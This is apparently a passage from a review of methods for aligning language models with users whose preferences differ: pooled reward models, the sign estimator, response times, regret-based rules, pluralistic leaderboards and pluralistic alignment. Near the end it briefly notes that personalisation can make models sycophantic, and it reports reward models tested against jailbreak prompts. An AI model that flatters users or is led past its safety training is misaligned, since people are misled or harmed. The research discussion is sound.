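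Better analysis of anonymous votes can't solve this problem in general. A wins 51.7% of votes in the 70–30 example, but it would win the same share if every user favoured it by 0.07 logits. With one vote per user, the data would look the same, even though B has the higher average utility in the 70–30 example and A would have it if all users agreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data. Solving the problem requires either more information or an assumption about users' tastes.

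Shirali and colleagues tested how much information about the voters is enough. The least demanding option is to record two votes by the same person. In the example, a randomly chosen user would pick A twice in a row 37% of the time, compared with 27% if everyone had the same 51.7% chance of picking it. The gap shows that users differ, and Shirali and colleagues use such gaps to correct the pooled model with

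share of votes for A ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × V

Here m is A's average lead, V is the variance of the lead across users, σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and σ″ is how sharply it bends.

This correction may be too weak when users differ a lot. In the example, the true V of 5.25 would put B ahead by about 0.2 logits, but the formula for estimating V from pairs of votes gives less than 2, which leaves A ahead. Shirali and colleagues did find that a stronger correction than their theory suggests worked better.

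At the other extreme, a developer could ask one user of each type to vote on every pair, and keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose there are ten types, of which seven favour A by 1 logit and three favour B by 4. When all ten agree, they choose B 99% of the time, because the odds depend on the sum of their preferences, which favours B by 5 logits (3 × 4 − 7 × 1 = 5). This method finds the right answer, but all ten agree only about once in 10,000 tries.

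Shirali and colleagues proved that methods that train a language model directly on such votes cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of user, any such method that reliably finds the best policy has to ignore every pair of responses on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. Personalised reward models could therefore be useful even to a developer who wants one response for everyone, as long as the models accurately estimate the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

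### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator works with anonymous votes but assumes that tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes a response more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. Under this assumption, the response most users prefer is always the one users like more on average.

Even when users' tastes are distributed symmetrically, a pooled model can make wrong predictions because it fits one set of weights to many kinds of pairs. Suppose everyone values extra length at 0.4 logits, while the value of a link averages 0.5 logits across users, with a standard deviation of 3. Because many users strongly like or dislike links, the vote on them is close to 50%, and a pooled model trained on an even mix of pairs gives links slightly less weight than length. It therefore predicts that a long response without a link will beat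 a short one with a link, although a small majority prefers the short one.

The sign estimator replaces the usual penalty of −log P with a count of wrong predictions. The model then only has to predict which response the majority prefers in each pair, not how large the majority is, so in this example it would correctly rank the link above the length.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones, without requiring their tastes to be symmetric. The sign estimator got the population's average preference wrong on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the pooled model. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error. A later summary of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicted preferences more accurately on real human feedback. The method may need a lot of data,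 since its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes.

The sign estimator doesn't help in the 70–30 example. Tastes there are lopsided, and a method that follows the majority still picks A.

### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times may reveal what votes leave out. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, base a method on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero, moves at an average speed v, and fluctuates randomly along the way. The person chooses A if the total reaches b and B if it reaches −b. The speed v is the difference in utility between the two responses, and b is how much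 evidence the person wants before deciding. The chance of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

The drift-diffusion model gives the same choice probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model, but it also predicts how long the choice takes. If an indifferent user takes 10 seconds on average, a user who favours A by 1 logit takes 9.2 seconds and one who favours B by 4 logits takes 4.8.

Echenique and colleagues count each vote as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time. They derived the weights so that the average weighted vote equals the average difference in utility. The weights also depend on b, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses. The method needs only one anonymous vote per person, and with enough votes it would correctly favour B in the 70–30 example.

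In the test on real people, 98 participants made 13,793 choices between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated average preference was about 4 degrees from the target with response times and 6 to 7 degrees without them. Both estimates were close to the target, so this test left little room for improvement.

Chatbot responses would be a harder test, because reading two long answers takes far longer than comparing two sums of money, and the reading time could hide the time spent deciding. The method also assumes that everyone has the same b. If some users are hastier than others, their quick clicks will look like strong preferences. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so developers would first have to collect them.

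### Is average utility the right goal?

Averaging lets one user's preference of 4 logits outweigh three other users' opposing preferences of 1 logit each. But a logit measures how consistently someone chooses, which may differ from how much the choice matters to them. Someone with firm views on bullet points would count for more than a hesitant person with a serious need. Even an intense preference may not deserve extra weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

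*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximising the reward of whichever group gets the least. The method first infers the groups and a reward model for each. The paper proves that a model trained on a single pooled reward falls short of what is best for a group by a minimum amount, which is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive tastes. In a demonstration with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and the minority wanted concise text. Pooled training produced very positive text that was no more concise.

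In the 70–30 example, this rule has no definite answer, because votes reveal differences in utility but not where each person's zero is. Suppose the majority's utilities are 1 for A and 0 for B. If the minority's are −4 and 0, the worst-off group gets −4 with A and 0 with B, so the rule picks B. If the minority's are 6 and 10, the worst-off group gets 1 with A and 0 with B, so the rule picks A, even though the votes are the same. Shirali and colleagues therefore reject the rule and argue for choosing the response with the highest average utility, since that choice doesn't depend on the zero points. A developer could set everyone's zero at a shared reference point, such as rejecting both responses, but that helps only if rejecting both is equally bad for everyone.

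Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this problem by minimising the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the utility it loses compared with the model that suits it best, so the zero points cancel out. The minority loses 4 logits if the model always gives A, and the majority loses 1 if it always gives B, so B is better. Giving B 80% of the time and A 20% is better still, because both groups then lose 0.8 logits on average. To train such a model, they take the types and their separate models from EM-DPO, then train a single model in rounds, each time giving more weight to the types with the most regret.

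Medium-length summaries also look better when measured by regret. No user type has a regret above 3 logits with a medium-length summary, whereas some users have a regret of 4 with a short or long one.

The main objection to minimising regret is that it ignores the size of each group. If 1% of users favoured B by 4 logits and 99% favoured A by 1, the rule would still pick B. The outcome also depends on how finely the developer divides users, because separating out a small group with strong tastes can change which response the rule picks.

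| Rule | Choice if 30% favour B | Choice if 1% favour B | Information needed | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (pooled model) | A, with 51.7% of votes | A, with 72.4% of votes | Anonymous votes | It ignores how strong preferences are |
| Average utility | B, by 0.5 logits | A, by 0.95 logits | The strength of preferences | Logits may not be comparable between people |
| Worst-off group's reward | Depends on the zero points | Depends on the zero points | Each group's reward and a shared zero | Votes don't reveal the zero points |
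| Largest regret | B | B | Each type's reward and best model | It ignores group size |

Maximising average utility seems most sensible for matters of style, where a poor match does nobody much harm. The case for minimising regret is stronger when the wrong response could seriously harm a few people, as in the Pell Grant example.

### Offering several models

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by offering a choice of models. In PRISM, no model was the first choice of a majority, so a good shortlist may serve people better than any single model. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for such shortlists called local stability. A shortlist of k models is stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list.

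Suppose 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top. This top three is not stable, because more than a third of users (the 40%) prefer f to all three models. Replacing c with f would make the set include every user's favourite.

Haghtalab and colleagues also construct another population that gives exactly the same vote shares for each pair of models, but in which every user's favourite is already a, b or c. Pairwise vote shares therefore can't show whether a leaderboard neglects a large group. Their method instead collects several comparisons from each user and picks later models to suit the users whom the earlier ones serve badly.

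The test used simulated users based on Arena votes for 20 models. Each user's ranking was a random variation on the ranking for one category of prompt. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley-Terry leaderboard broke the 1/k rule for the top four and top five models. The new methods never did. However, the simulated users' rankings differ because the users ask different things, which isn't the same as having different tastes.

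The guarantee that Haghtalab and colleagues proved is also much weaker than the simulation results. For a full ranking, it limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 64/k, where k is the number of models on the shortlist, so it is useful only if the shortlist has more than 64 models. The method must also choose which models each user compares, so it can't use votes that a site has already collected.

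Local stability doesn't help a developer who can offer only one model. When k is 1, the rule allows up to 100% of users to prefer another model, so any choice satisfies it. A shortlist also leaves users to find the model that suits them, and the rule doesn't guarantee a place on it for the preferred model of a group smaller than 1/k of users.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A single model can also serve people with different values without settling on one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this, each requiring a different prediction.

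| Form | What the model does | What the developer must predict |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents the whole range of reasonable answers | Which answers many people would accept as reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | What a person with that perspective would want or say |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | The share of the population that would give each answer |

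Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the range of reasonable answers, is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas the public finds acceptable. It needs no information about the individual user, which makes it suitable for contested moral or political questions. It works less well for style, because a response can't be both short and long. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a model that presents a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates a false balance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, combined the outputs of several models that each represented a community.

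*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that steerable pluralism includes personalisation, since a personalised model follows one user's values. Steerable pluralism therefore requires harder predictions than the other two kinds of pluralism, unless users say what they want. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering towards a broadly defined group can reduce its members to a stereotype. The weak results of demographic prompting are another reason for caution.

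Distributional pluralism requires knowing only what share of a group prefers each response, which methods such as GPO can estimate. It is useful for simulating surveys but serves individual users poorly. If 70% of users prefer response A to response B and a model gives A 70% of the time, only 58% of users get the response they prefer (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% if it always gives A. The model would also repeat harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. Sorensen and colleagues found signs that standard alignment training makes models worse at matching a population's distribution of responses, which matters to researchers who want to use chatbots in place of survey respondents.

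Specialised methods don't necessarily do better than plain prompting. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, measures the range of values in a response, how faithfully it keeps to a given perspective, and how closely a model's answers match a population's. Prompting gave better results on this benchmark than Modular Pluralism, a specialised method.

### Who sets the limits on personalisation?

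A developer should refuse some requests for a different perspective. A user may prefer a false answer, or one that helps them harm someone else, and personalisation can make models more sycophantic. Shirali and colleagues note that a single policy may be better where a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual tastes. Sorensen and colleagues want users to be able to steer a model widely, but within limits that might rule out hate speech, for example.

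An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives another reason to treat safety as a limit rather than as one more preference to average. They trained reward models on a dataset in which people had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both kinds of judgment.

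To reduce this, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a range of possible utilities for each response and used the low end as its score. A response that is very helpful but also very harmful then scores badly. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The reward model trained only on harmlessness was still much safer, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

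Someone has to set any limits, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. People disagree about harm as well as style, and Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings showed that they disagree even with others of the same gender, ethnicity or politics. Because a limit applies to everyone, a developer can't resolve this disagreement by personalising and has to choose a rule for combining people's views. A majority vote could repeat the pooling error, because a response may harm only a few people, and their votes don't measure how badly it would harm them.
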